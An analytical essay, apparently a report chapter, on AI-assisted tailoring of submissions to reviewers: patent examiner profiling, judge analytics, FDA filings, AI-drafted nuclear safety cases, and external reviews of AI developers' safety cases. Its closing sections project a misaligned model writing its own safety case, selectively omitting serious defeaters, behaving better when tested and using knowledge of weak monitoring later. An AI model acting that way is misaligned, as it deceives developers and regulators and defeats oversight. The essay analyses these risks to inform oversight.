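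Examiners' incentives have recently moved in both directions. Supervisors must now review senior examiners' first actions. The Barnes & Thornburg attorney expects this to help applicants but has not yet seen it do so. The law firm Sterne Kessler points to an August 2025 memo instructing examiners to reject a borderline claim as ineligible only if it is more likely than not ineligible. The firm also expects AI search tools to make examiners' results more alike. A profile based on five years of decisions would be slow to reflect these changes.

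### Steering an application towards an examiner

An examiner profile is useful before filing only if the applicant can predict who will examine the application. For years, many researchers treated the assignment of examiners as random. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár explain in *Leniency Designs* (2025) that many art units assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, while others gave each application to the first available examiner. Schuster's *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* (2023) also describes assignment within a unit as random.

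Righi and Simcoe had already found evidence that patent applications were not assigned to examiners at random. Individual examiners received a narrower range of technologies than random matching would produce, even within detailed subclasses, and applications with broader claims were not distributed randomly among them either. Examiners were less specialised in computers and software, so assignment may have been closer to random in those fields.

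In October 2020, the USPTO began routing patent applications to examiners automatically. According to its examining manual, the system uses an application's classification symbols, which describe the technology, to find the best available examiner and assigns the case directly to that person. Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing* reports that Hirshfeld, then the office's patents commissioner, presented the change as a more precise way of matching cases to examiners.

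*A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* summarises results from Pairolero and de Grazia (2026), who found that new assignments became more similar to examiners' earlier work and that the change effectively ended quasi-random assignment. A July 2022 update to a 2017 post on the patent-law blog Written Description includes a warning to researchers about this. Jang and colleagues still call assignment effectively random within a technology area, but that description fits the years before 2020 better.

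The change makes examiner data more useful before filing, because an application is now more likely to go to an examiner whose past cases closely resemble it. It also makes the data harder to interpret. If the system keeps sending one examiner the hardest kind of case, that examiner's allowance rate will fall even if they are no stricter than before.

Vendors sell tools that predict which art unit, or group of examiners, will receive a patent application. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s Increased Automation of Patent Assignments* (2022) names Juristat, Patent Bots, PatSnap and Serco, and says attorneys can use such tools to influence where an application goes. Patent Bots' tool makes five guesses and is counted as correct if any of them is right. Its accuracy rose over two years although only its data had changed, which the article takes as a sign that the office had become more predictable. A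 reader objected that the article's accuracy graph had no error bars and that the rise could be noise. The article also suggests that fully automating assignments could eventually allow near-perfect prediction, even of the individual examiner.

To steer an application, an attorney drafts the text, runs it through the predictor, and rewrites it if the likely unit has a low allowance rate. Borella advises avoiding business language, describing the technical benefits repeatedly, and using steering tools to stay away from the units where the 24 examiners worked. The attorney has to do this before filing, because a continuation (a follow-up application with different claims) usually goes to the same examiner.

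Avoiding one very strict examiner helps an applicant less, on average, than one might expect from the figures. Suppose a unit has 20 examiners with equal workloads, and 19 allow 55% of cases while one allows 6%. The possibility of drawing the strict examiner lowers an applicant's overall chance of allowance by about 2.5 percentage points. The gain from moving to a unit with a higher average looks larger, but it is overstated because much of the difference between units comes from their subject matter, and an application's subject matter stays the same when it moves.

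Whether steering is fair depends on the invention. If an attorney has described a real improvement in computer security mostly in terms of customers and invoices, removing those terms helps the office find an examiner who understands security. But a pricing scheme described as if it were a technical invention may reach an examiner who does not know where to look for earlier pricing schemes, which would make the search worse. The office has some protection because the classification symbols that determine routing are supposed to represent what the applicant claims, and examiners can challenge a classification before they start work.

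Under the old system, some companies went further and tried to avoid tough examiners. Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, studied 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. Applicants must tell the patent office about relevant earlier patents they know of, and those citations influenced who examined the case. In their first disclosure, some firms cited patents that lenient examiners had handled. They waited until the office had chosen an examiner before citing patents that tough examiners had handled.

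Firms did this mainly where the technology was important to them, competitors held many overlapping patents, and lawsuits were rare. Lawsuits matter because lenient examiners tend to grant weaker patents, which courts are more likely to strike down. Automated routing by classification symbols probably makes this method less effective, but the study shows that applicants were willing to manipulate assignment long before AI could do it for them.

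### Judges

Lawyers can buy similar statistics about judges. LexisNexis's Lex Machina and Westlaw's Litigation Analytics report how often a named US judge grants a particular kind of motion and how long the judge usually takes. Context, another LexisNexis product, identifies the opinions and passages a judge cites most often, so that a lawyer can rely on them in a brief. France has banned the publication of such profiles.

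A judge's grant rate usually rests on fewer comparable decisions than a patent examiner's allowance rate. If a judge has granted 18 of 30 motions of one type, the rate is 60%, but the margin of error is about 18 points either way. Lawyers can also distort the rate by using it. If they know that a judge rarely grants a certain motion, they will tend to file it only when they have a very good case. The judge's grant rate then rises, and a strict judge looks average in the profile.

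As with patent examiners, choosing the judge may matter more than tailoring the argument. Until July 2022, a company suing for patent infringement in the Western District of Texas could in effect select a judge by filing in Waco. The court then began assigning patent cases filed there to its judges at random. Statistics from before the change cover cases that plaintiffs chose to bring before that judge, so they are weak evidence of how the judge would treat a typical case.

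AI simulations go beyond these statistics by trying to predict a judge's questions or reasoning. Even for Supreme Court justices, models working from past opinions did only modestly better than guessing. Neal Katyal's victory in the tariff case adds almost nothing to this evidence, because nobody knows how the justices would have voted if he had prepared without AI.

Unlike a Supreme Court justice, a trial judge has no colleagues on the case, so one person's preferences can decide it. But most trial judges have written far less than justices have, which gives a model less to learn from. In either court, opposing lawyers can study the same profile and point out what a tailored brief leaves out.

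### Drug regulators

Profiling individual regulators is an established practice in the drug industry. *Regulatory Intelligence Reimagined*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, has one chapter on profiling FDA divisions and reviewers and another on profiling participants in meetings with health authorities. The AI tools that companies discuss publicly focus less on individuals. One likely reason is that physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists each examine part of a drug application, so any one reviewer's habits matter less than a patent examiner's.

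Peer AI uses regulators' past responses to predict the questions they will ask about a new application. Its chief executive, Anita Modi, told Pharmaceutical Technology that this lets companies deal with questions before they submit. The article gives no accuracy figure, and a single figure could mislead. If a tool listed 200 possible questions and the regulator asked 20, 18 of them on the list, the tool's coverage would be 90%, but the company would have prepared answers to 182 questions the regulator didn't ask.

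The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk uses AI to find the questions that regulators ask it repeatedly, according to Ibrahim Kamstrup-Akkaoui, a vice-president there. He said the company's tests suggest AI could also make it much easier to adapt a submission to different countries' requirements. He expects AI agents to handle the whole process, from trial to submission, within a couple of years.

A repeated question is good evidence that something is missing from a company's documents. If regulators always ask what happened to patients who dropped out of a trial, the company can report it in its first submission and save both sides weeks. But the company may instead learn to write a paragraph that stops regulators from asking without answering the question. They may then miss a trial in which patients left because the drug made them ill.

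Other companies' rejections would be even more informative, but until recently outsiders seldom saw them. When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its present form, it sends a complete response letter that lists its reasons and often suggests how to fix the problems. For most of its history, the agency kept these letters confidential, and companies decided what to reveal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column from October 2026, cites an analysis by FDA researchers of 61 letters and the press releases that followed. The letters gave 687 reasons, and the press releases included 93 of them.

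The FDA's letters gave about 11 reasons each, of which the public learned one or two. A reviewer model built from press releases would have been nearly useless, while a large company or a consultant with many clients could learn from the letters. Publishing them reduces this advantage, but also gives everyone better material for predicting the FDA's objections.

The supply of letters is not yet secure. The FDA had begun releasing them soon after sending them, but paused in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer. It confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication a few days later. The firm mainly requested advance notice, so that companies could contest what the agency planned to leave visible. Removing trade secrets also takes a lot of staff time, which is why, according to former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, the letters were not published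 during his tenure. If the redactions are heavy or inconsistent, they will partly determine what models trained on the letters learn.

The letters could also help test Pharmaceutical Technology's claim that many rejections have more to do with packaging than with data. The 2014 FDA study that Modi cites for the high failure rate gives that claim little support. The reasons it found for first-round failures included uncertainty about the right dose, measures of success that did not reflect a meaningful benefit to patients, and results that differed between trials.

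Better writing may solve such a problem when the evidence exists but is scattered across several reports. Otherwise the company needs a new analysis or a new trial. Researchers could sort the published reasons into missing evidence, unfavourable evidence and badly presented evidence, though they will not always be able to tell from a letter alone which kind the reviewer faced. Presentation may also matter less in future, because in April 2026 the FDA announced steps towards trials in which it can see the data as researchers collect them, before a company writes about them.

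Drug companies are adapting to the FDA's software as well as its staff. Elsa, the agency's AI tool for reviewers, can generate summaries, tables and code. Tsang's *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA’s new AI tool* collected early advice on writing for Elsa when the FDA had offered none. Brandon Rice of Weave Bio, which sells software for preparing submissions, recommended removing ambiguous language because it can lead a model to produce a wrong summary. Brynn Stanley, a lawyer, noted that human readers also need unambiguous language but are better at working out what a writer meant.

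Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories, which runs safety studies, was concerned that Elsa might flag minor abnormalities in animals that have nothing to do with the drug. Such abnormalities are often present in these studies, and human reviewers generally recognise them as unrelated. Bulera said drug companies had begun asking his firm about such findings after submitting their applications, and he advised study directors to explain them in the original report. He did not establish that Elsa had prompted the questions.

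Clear language helps any reader, and a correct explanation of why a finding is harmless saves time. But AI reviewers of scientific papers have sometimes treated a discussion of a limitation as if it removed the limitation. If Elsa does the same, a confident explanation could keep a real side effect out of the summary that a reviewer reads first.

It is unclear how much the FDA's reviewers rely on Elsa. People in the medical device industry have complained that its output includes invented content and that it is limited by its training on a small amount of public data. Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced it, resigned in May 2026. A company that tailors its submissions to Elsa therefore risks the agency changing or replacing the tool before the review is over.

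### Auditors and tax inspectors

The same methods would be harder to use on financial auditors. Since 2017, US accounting firms have had to disclose who leads each public company's audit, so an outsider can find a partner's other clients. But auditors give nearly all public companies a clean opinion on their accounts, so the opinions reveal little about individual partners. A company would want to know which estimates a partner tends to challenge and what evidence resolves those challenges, but that information is in private working papers. The company's own finance department may have the best available data if it has worked with the same partner for several years.

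Tax inspectors leave even less of a public record, because US tax returns and the examinations of them are confidential. Consumer tax software can warn that an unusually large deduction may attract attention, but this predicts whether the tax authority will look at a return, not how a particular inspector will respond. A large advisory firm with thousands of past clients could build profiles of individual inspectors from its own files. If so, only the few firms with enough cases would have the advantage, as with rejection letters before the FDA published them.

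### Whether profiling raises approval rates

Juristat's *Patent Attorneys and Agents* advertises an analysis of seven years of data on how top professionals "consistently outperform". Even if the best attorneys all use analytics, their results may also reflect richer clients, stronger inventions and more time for each case, and a firm that pays for data on every examiner is probably careful in other ways too.

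The data can also raise a firm's approval rate by changing what it files. Suppose a company has 100 inventions, 60 with an 80% chance of a patent and 40 with a 30% chance. If it files them all, it can expect 60 patents and an approval rate of 60%. If it drops the 40 weak ones because of a forecast, its approval rate rises to 80%, but it can expect only 48 patents, and no application has improved. The company may save money, and the patent office has 40 fewer applications to read. Anyone who advertised the tool by comparing the two rates would wrongly attribute the 20-point rise to more persuasive applications.

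A law firm could measure the effect of examiner profiles by giving them to its attorneys for a random half of their applications. It would need about 3,500 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the allowance rate from 70% to 73%. This is feasible for a very large firm or a vendor with many customers.

Such a study should measure more than the allowance rate, because an attorney can nearly always improve the odds of allowance by claiming less. A patent that covers only one unusual version of a product is easy to get, but competitors can easily avoid it. The firm would therefore also have to compare how broad the granted claims were. An easy examiner is also not always good for the applicant. A former examiner who commented on Borella's article argued that a demanding examination, with a thorough search and clear reasons on the record, leaves a patent less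 vulnerable to a competitor's challenge. The firm would therefore also have to compare, some years later, how many of the patents survived a challenge.

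## AI-drafted safety cases for nuclear and AI regulators

AI already drafts patent applications, where the usual harm from a misleading document is a patent that should not have been granted. It has now begun to draft safety documents for nuclear reactors. Gordian, a tool from Everstar, produced a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in one day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). A team of people would typically need four to six weeks.

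### A reactor chapter in a day

The chapter followed the requirements of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Gordian produced it by converting safety documents that experts had written for a generic gas-cooled reactor under the energy department's own approval process for demonstration reactors.

*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes how Gordian works. In a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, Gordian searches the source documents and passes relevant excerpts to a language model, which must cite them in what it writes. The tool could also consult federal regulations and the NRC's public document database. Experts wrote instructions for each step, specifying what every section must contain, which rules it must meet and how the model should check its output.

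A specialist who read the result judged it about what one would expect of a first draft. It was incomplete where the source documents were. Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information, but it sometimes confused a safety limit with an operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 300 and 320 degrees, and the fuel may suffer damage above 350. A draft that gives 350 as the top of the operating range would let operators run the reactor with no safety margin. Citations would not expose the mistake, because both numbers appear in the source documents.

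In its announcement, the energy department praised the chapter's rigour and depth but did not mention this problem, which a spokesperson described to Nuclear News a week later. The one-day figure also covers only the production of the draft. A separate test gives a better idea of the total saving. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o, now an old model, to write one chapter for a test facility at Idaho National Laboratory. Specialists there found it an acceptable first draft and expected such tools to cut the work by about half. The two results are compatible if experts spend weeks correcting what the AI writes in a day. The 50% is a forecast, though, and nobody in the study timed the work with and without AI through to a finished document.

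The department next plans an AI agent, in effect a reviewer model of the NRC's guidance, that will check drafts before submission. As in the experiments on scientific papers, repeated revision could help a draft pass the agent's checks without improving the analysis behind it. The NRC's database also holds its past questions to applicants, so a company could train a similar agent to predict what the commission's reviewers will ask.

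Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, describe a drafting system from Idaho National Laboratory that already works partly in this way. They used it to draft 53 sections of a safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University from about 140 documents. Before writing a section, the system scores how well the documents cover each topic the NRC requires and marks where evidence is missing. The applicant can use the resulting list of gaps to estimate which questions the NRC is likely to ask. The system also looks for quantities whose values differ between chapters, since such inconsistencies cause the most NRC questions about research reactors.

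After drafting, the software compares each sentence with the source excerpts and flags any whose similarity score is below 0.30. A second language model can then check whether the evidence supports the flagged sentences. This procedure would probably miss an error like Gordian's. A sentence that gives 350 degrees as the operating maximum is very similar to a source sentence that gives it as the safety limit, so the software would not flag it for the second model to check. The search for conflicting values would also miss the error if every chapter repeated it.

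An applicant could use the list of gaps to fix them or to hide them. Mandelli and colleagues suggest submitting the second model's assessments along with the report. If applicants did so, the NRC could at least see which sentences had raised doubts during drafting.

Before the Gordian test, Guerra and Khlaaf had objected to AI-written licensing documents in a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. They argue that the industry mistakes the purpose of licensing. An operator writes a safety analysis so that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and can control them, and the document records that understanding. A language model could produce text that seems to comply with every rule but contains small errors or omissions. People tend to trust the output of automated systems, so checking such a text properly might take longer than writing it. Guerra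 and Khlaaf also worry about giving AI models sensitive nuclear data that could help someone build a weapon.

The mix-up between limits and ranges is a good example of the subtle error they predicted, though someone caught it. Their evidence that language models are inaccurate is less relevant. They cite a test in which GPT-4o got fewer than half of a set of factual questions right, but it was answering from memory, whereas Gordian works from the applicant's documents. They also claim that checking a draft would take longer than writing one, which contradicts the forecast from Idaho. An experiment could settle this by timing both methods until the document is approved and counting the errors left in each version.

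### Whether writing can be separated from understanding

A safety case is one kind of assurance case. Other kinds make similar arguments about properties such as security and reliability. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can help with such arguments. They found 14 works that proposed using the models to write arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Eight of the works tested the idea, and none showed that it was effective.

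In some of the tests, a model answered questions about the notation engineers use to draw assurance cases, but the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written. But the human examples existed before the models' training ended, so the models may have remembered them. Most of the examples were also short academic ones, far simpler than a real case for an aircraft.

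Graydon and Lehman found a lack of evidence that AI drafting works, but they did not show that it fails. They ask what any benefit should be measured against. If a model finds defeaters by repeating common patterns, for instance, a printed checklist of those patterns might do as well. They also doubt that AI can save much money, because most of the cost of an assurance case is in the thinking, which they do not believe can be automated. Stronger models have made it harder to argue that AI cannot do this thinking, but the people responsible for a system still need to understand it.

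*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of effort in writing a safety case. Some effort comes from awkward documents and scattered information, and a tool can remove it without harm. Other effort is how engineers come to understand the system. An engineer who has to write that a driverless forklift always stops in time must ask under what conditions this is true, and that may be when she thinks of wet floors. If she starts with a fluent AI-written paragraph, she is more likely to ask whether it is accurate.

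In signalling theory, the effort of writing matters only as a sign to the reviewer. Bloomfield's argument implies that it has value even if no reviewer reads the document. If he is right, demanding better evidence would let the regulator judge the forklift but would not restore the company's understanding of it.

Bloomfield also warns that AI output is articulate and persuasive. When he used ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to look for defeaters in a real project, he found that it helped clarify his ideas but was somewhat addictive and liable to displace actual thinking. In his judgement, the models found the general class of the most important defeater, but not the defeater itself.

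He then used a method from ecology to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed. If one list has n₁ items, another has n₂, and m items appear on both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. For example, two lists of 40 with 20 items in common give an estimate of 80 defeaters, 60 of which the models found. Bloomfield's own lists gave an estimate of about 70, which he calls speculative. The formula assumes that the lists are independent. If similar training led both models to the same 32 items, the estimate would fall to 50, and an engineer using the second AI as a check might wrongly conclude that only two defeaters were missing.

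In another trial, Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and back into English. The meaning changed or disappeared in 13% of them. One claim, for example, lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". Translating back helps to reveal errors, but not when the second translation repeats a mistake in the first. These were small trials with 2025 models, and they did not measure how well anyone understood the system afterwards. Bloomfield presents the effect on understanding as a hypothesis to test.

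### Newer tests of drafting and review

Some newer research has used real company documents. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire detector that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. The model searched the manufacturer's files repeatedly and built each case from claims, arguments and evidence. It linked 307 of 356 pieces of evidence (86%) to a source, and the researchers treat the other 49 as a guide to what the manufacturer has not documented.

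A link shows where a statement came from but doesn't establish that the source is right. The team also trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another, and tested it on an independent auditor's records for the same product. It was correct 88% of the time, but the test had at most 30 pairs of statements, so two or three more errors would have brought it below 80%. The model checks only for support within the text. The forklift company's pooled failure rate would do well on such a test, because the trials do support it.

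The wildfire detector is in a category of products that the law lets manufacturers assess themselves, so an AI-written safety case could go from the drafting tool to the company's files without an outside expert reading it first.

Finding good defeaters is also difficult to automate, partly because experts disagree about which ones are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

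Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when most ratings are the same. For example, the experts' ratings of why the cruise control defeaters mattered matched in 42 of 75 cases, but both experts gave the top mark so often that chance alone would have produced about 43 matches. They still disagreed on the other 33. Rohlinger and colleagues propose replacing such judgements with an automatic scorer, trained on defeaters that the experts had rated alike. The scorer was more consistent, but its training gave it no information about which expert was right in the disputed cases. As long as experts disagree this much about what counts as a serious objection, an applicant can gain from knowing which of them will assess its case.

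AI could also help the assessor. A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). *LLMs as Judges* cites earlier work suggesting that reviewers of such cases may check the presentation more than the argument. Polished AI drafting would make that habit more dangerous. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases, and most did fairly well, with DeepSeek-R1 ahead of GPT-4.1. But some of the reviews were too generic to be useful or raised problems that did not exist, and the team concluded that people still had to refine them.

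All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study rated reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A more relevant test of tailoring would hide serious flaws in cases written to persuade, then count how many flaws human and AI reviewers find.

### What AI developers have to submit

A nuclear operator needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor, but under most rules for advanced AI, developers only have to write safety documents, and a regulator has the power to follow up. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. The office can also restrict a model's access to the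 market.

Under an official code of practice that gives developers a way to comply, those with the most capable models write a framework describing how they manage severe risks. They also write a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, which is similar to a safety case. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must also set out who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. These people must have access to the information and knowledge they need. A developer that let AI write the whole model report might struggle to meet that requirement in substance, because the person who owns a risk has to understand the argument that it is acceptable.

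California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks they have assessed from using models internally. No general US federal statute imposes a similar duty. Neither the EU code nor the Californian law requires a regulator to approve the document before a model is released, so a developer that tailors one would mainly be trying to avoid questions and investigations.

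The AI Office has few people to ask those questions. Stan puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and of how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify evaluation results and the amount of computing used.

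Even accurate results can mislead if the developer decides how to produce them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as choices. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on each attempt. A developer that makes small changes to the test and stops at the first pass has about a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. If it reports only the passing attempt, the regulator will take the result for much stronger evidence than it is. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices so that regulators can see which ones each developer made.

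### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments in detail. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. In one section, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

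The crucial question in the employee survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out.

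Five of the 16 employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Since Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could lower the apparent risk but was unlikely to raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

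METR also objected that ruling out full automation is not enough, because AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI research dangerously. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

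In the original version of its review, METR (2026) counted the misreported survey answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence and no longer listed any problems with presentation. The significant problems with the reasoning remained, because Anthropic had not run a better survey. METR rated presentation and reasoning separately, so readers could see that only the presentation had improved. A single overall score would have risen after the correction, which might have suggested that the evidence was stronger.

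Anthropic could ask for redactions or veto publication of the whole review. It did neither, and METR wants future reviews to go without the general veto. A veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed, and a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would at least have noticed if no review had appeared.

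METR had reached a similar verdict in March on a different argument, about whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developers. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Under the NRC's rule of permission first, a regulator would have had to decide on Opus 4.6 without that reassurance, and both of Anthropic's arguments would have been considerably less convincing.

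Outside review is also still largely up to the developer. Anthropic's policy is to publish risk reports every three to six months and to work towards regular external review of them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but had not, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by writing its own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR chose the questions and the structure of the argument, so the companies would have had less opportunity to shape either.

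Six reviewers with much less access studied a safety case from Google DeepMind. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the work, and Bloomfield was one of them. The case claimed that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It had two steps:

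1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to tests.

The conclusion follows if both steps are true. The reviewers concentrated on the first and found that it rested mostly on an analogy with human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually kept from doing severe harm. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These cases show that a single change that gets past ordinary checks can cause severe harm. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice.

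The case also never defined severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own thresholds, including losses of more than $1 billion. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research. They praised the company for publishing the case, which made their review possible.

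The work took about four person-months. At that rate, the AI Office's 36 evaluators could review 108 such cases a year if they did nothing else. But this case covered one kind of risk in one model, and the reviewers ran no tests of their own. Ten developers that each released three models a year, with a case for each of four risks, would produce 120 cases a year.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the case when a project begins and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI cases the paper examines mostly argue, at the end of development, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, without citing the design decisions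 that made a crash unlikely. They warn that the result could be "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made, although they accept that the researchers who write these cases do not intend this.

This difference affects how easily AI can tailor a case. In a day, a language model can turn a folder of test results into a good argument for release, and it can frame that argument for a particular reviewer. A record of decisions is harder to tailor if engineers made and dated them over two years, before anyone knew who the reviewer would be.

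### Tuning a case to an AI evaluator

Neither METR's reviews nor the review by Barrett and colleagues describes a developer that used AI to fit its safety case to a particular regulator or evaluator. The nuclear drafting systems tailor submissions to the NRC's guidance and usual questions, not to individual reviewers. Any account of how a developer might tune a case to an AI evaluator is therefore a projection.

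An AI tailoring a safety case to its reviewers would have some useful material. METR labels each of its objections by type and severity and recommends improvements, and Barrett and colleagues list what a reviewer should ask for at every stage. A handful of reviews is too few to train a statistical model, but a developer could give them to a language model and ask it to criticise a draft as METR would. Companies that receive requests from the AI Office also learn what its staff want to know, which their competitors may not.

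Much of the advice would probably lead developers to fix real flaws. METR recommended that future surveys include an option such as "less than 1%", and a developer that did so would learn something about its own model. The same forecast could also lead the developer to drop the survey and rely on a kind of evidence that METR had never criticised, which would reduce the reviewer's objections without making the case stronger.

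Developers that publish reports every few months could also learn from repeated contact with the same evaluator. Like the sender in Pan and colleagues' model, an AI developer might gradually weaken its evidence, even without planning to, by leaving out whatever the last reviewer did not seem to need. METR offers some protection against this by asking for more than the report contains. For its March review, it sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. A developer that cannot foresee all the questions has a reason to keep the evidence behind its claims in good order.

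### If the model writes its own case

Unlike a reactor, a language model could write the safety case for its own release. Developers would have practical reasons to let it, since their newest model is often their best writer and may have helped run the tests. The effects of this are also a projection, but the most important change would be that the safety case's author might have its own goals.

In ordinary tailoring, the developer knows about a weakness that the reviewer does not. But if the assessed model is misaligned and drafts its own safety case, it may deceive both the developer and the regulator. Suppose a careful search would turn up 20 defeaters, two of them serious. An honest but careless drafter that omits two at random has a 1 in 190 chance of omitting both serious ones. A drafter trying to get the case approved can omit exactly those two. A check that measures only the share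 of defeaters missed would rate the two drafters as equally reliable, because each missed 10%.

Bloomfield lists scheming and misalignment among the reasons why automating safety work with AI differs from earlier kinds of automation. A model that drafts its own safety case could also affect the evidence. Some models can detect when they are being tested and might behave better then, and a model that helped to write the test or summarise the results would have more ways to influence the findings. To draft the case, the model would need to read how the developer monitors it and where the monitoring is weak, and a scheming model could use that information later.

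Having a different model write the case removes the direct conflict of interest, but only partly if the two models share training data or methods. A similar problem can arise when regulators use AI to summarise the case. Kaneko found that AI reviewers tend to score text somewhat higher when the same model wrote it, so a summary by the assessed model, or a closely related one, might be too favourable.

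In a safety case like Google DeepMind's, the draft itself would also be evidence about the model. The company argued that its model lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness needed for serious scheming. A model would show some of that awareness if it could explain its own limits persuasively, anticipate how evaluators would probe them and tailor the argument to those evaluators. The draft would be weaker evidence if people gave the model all the relevant facts and told it who the readers were. If they didn't, the developer would have to explain why a model that could write such a document should be considered incapable of deceiving its readers.

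## Effects on review institutions

Outsiders seldom see how regulators respond to safety cases, but employers, research funders and conferences judge thousands of applications and keep records of the results. Those records are the best evidence so far of how AI changes review as a whole. Nearly all of them concern general AI drafting, where an applicant has a language model write or polish a text, rather than models of individual reviewers.

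### Writing as a sign of merit

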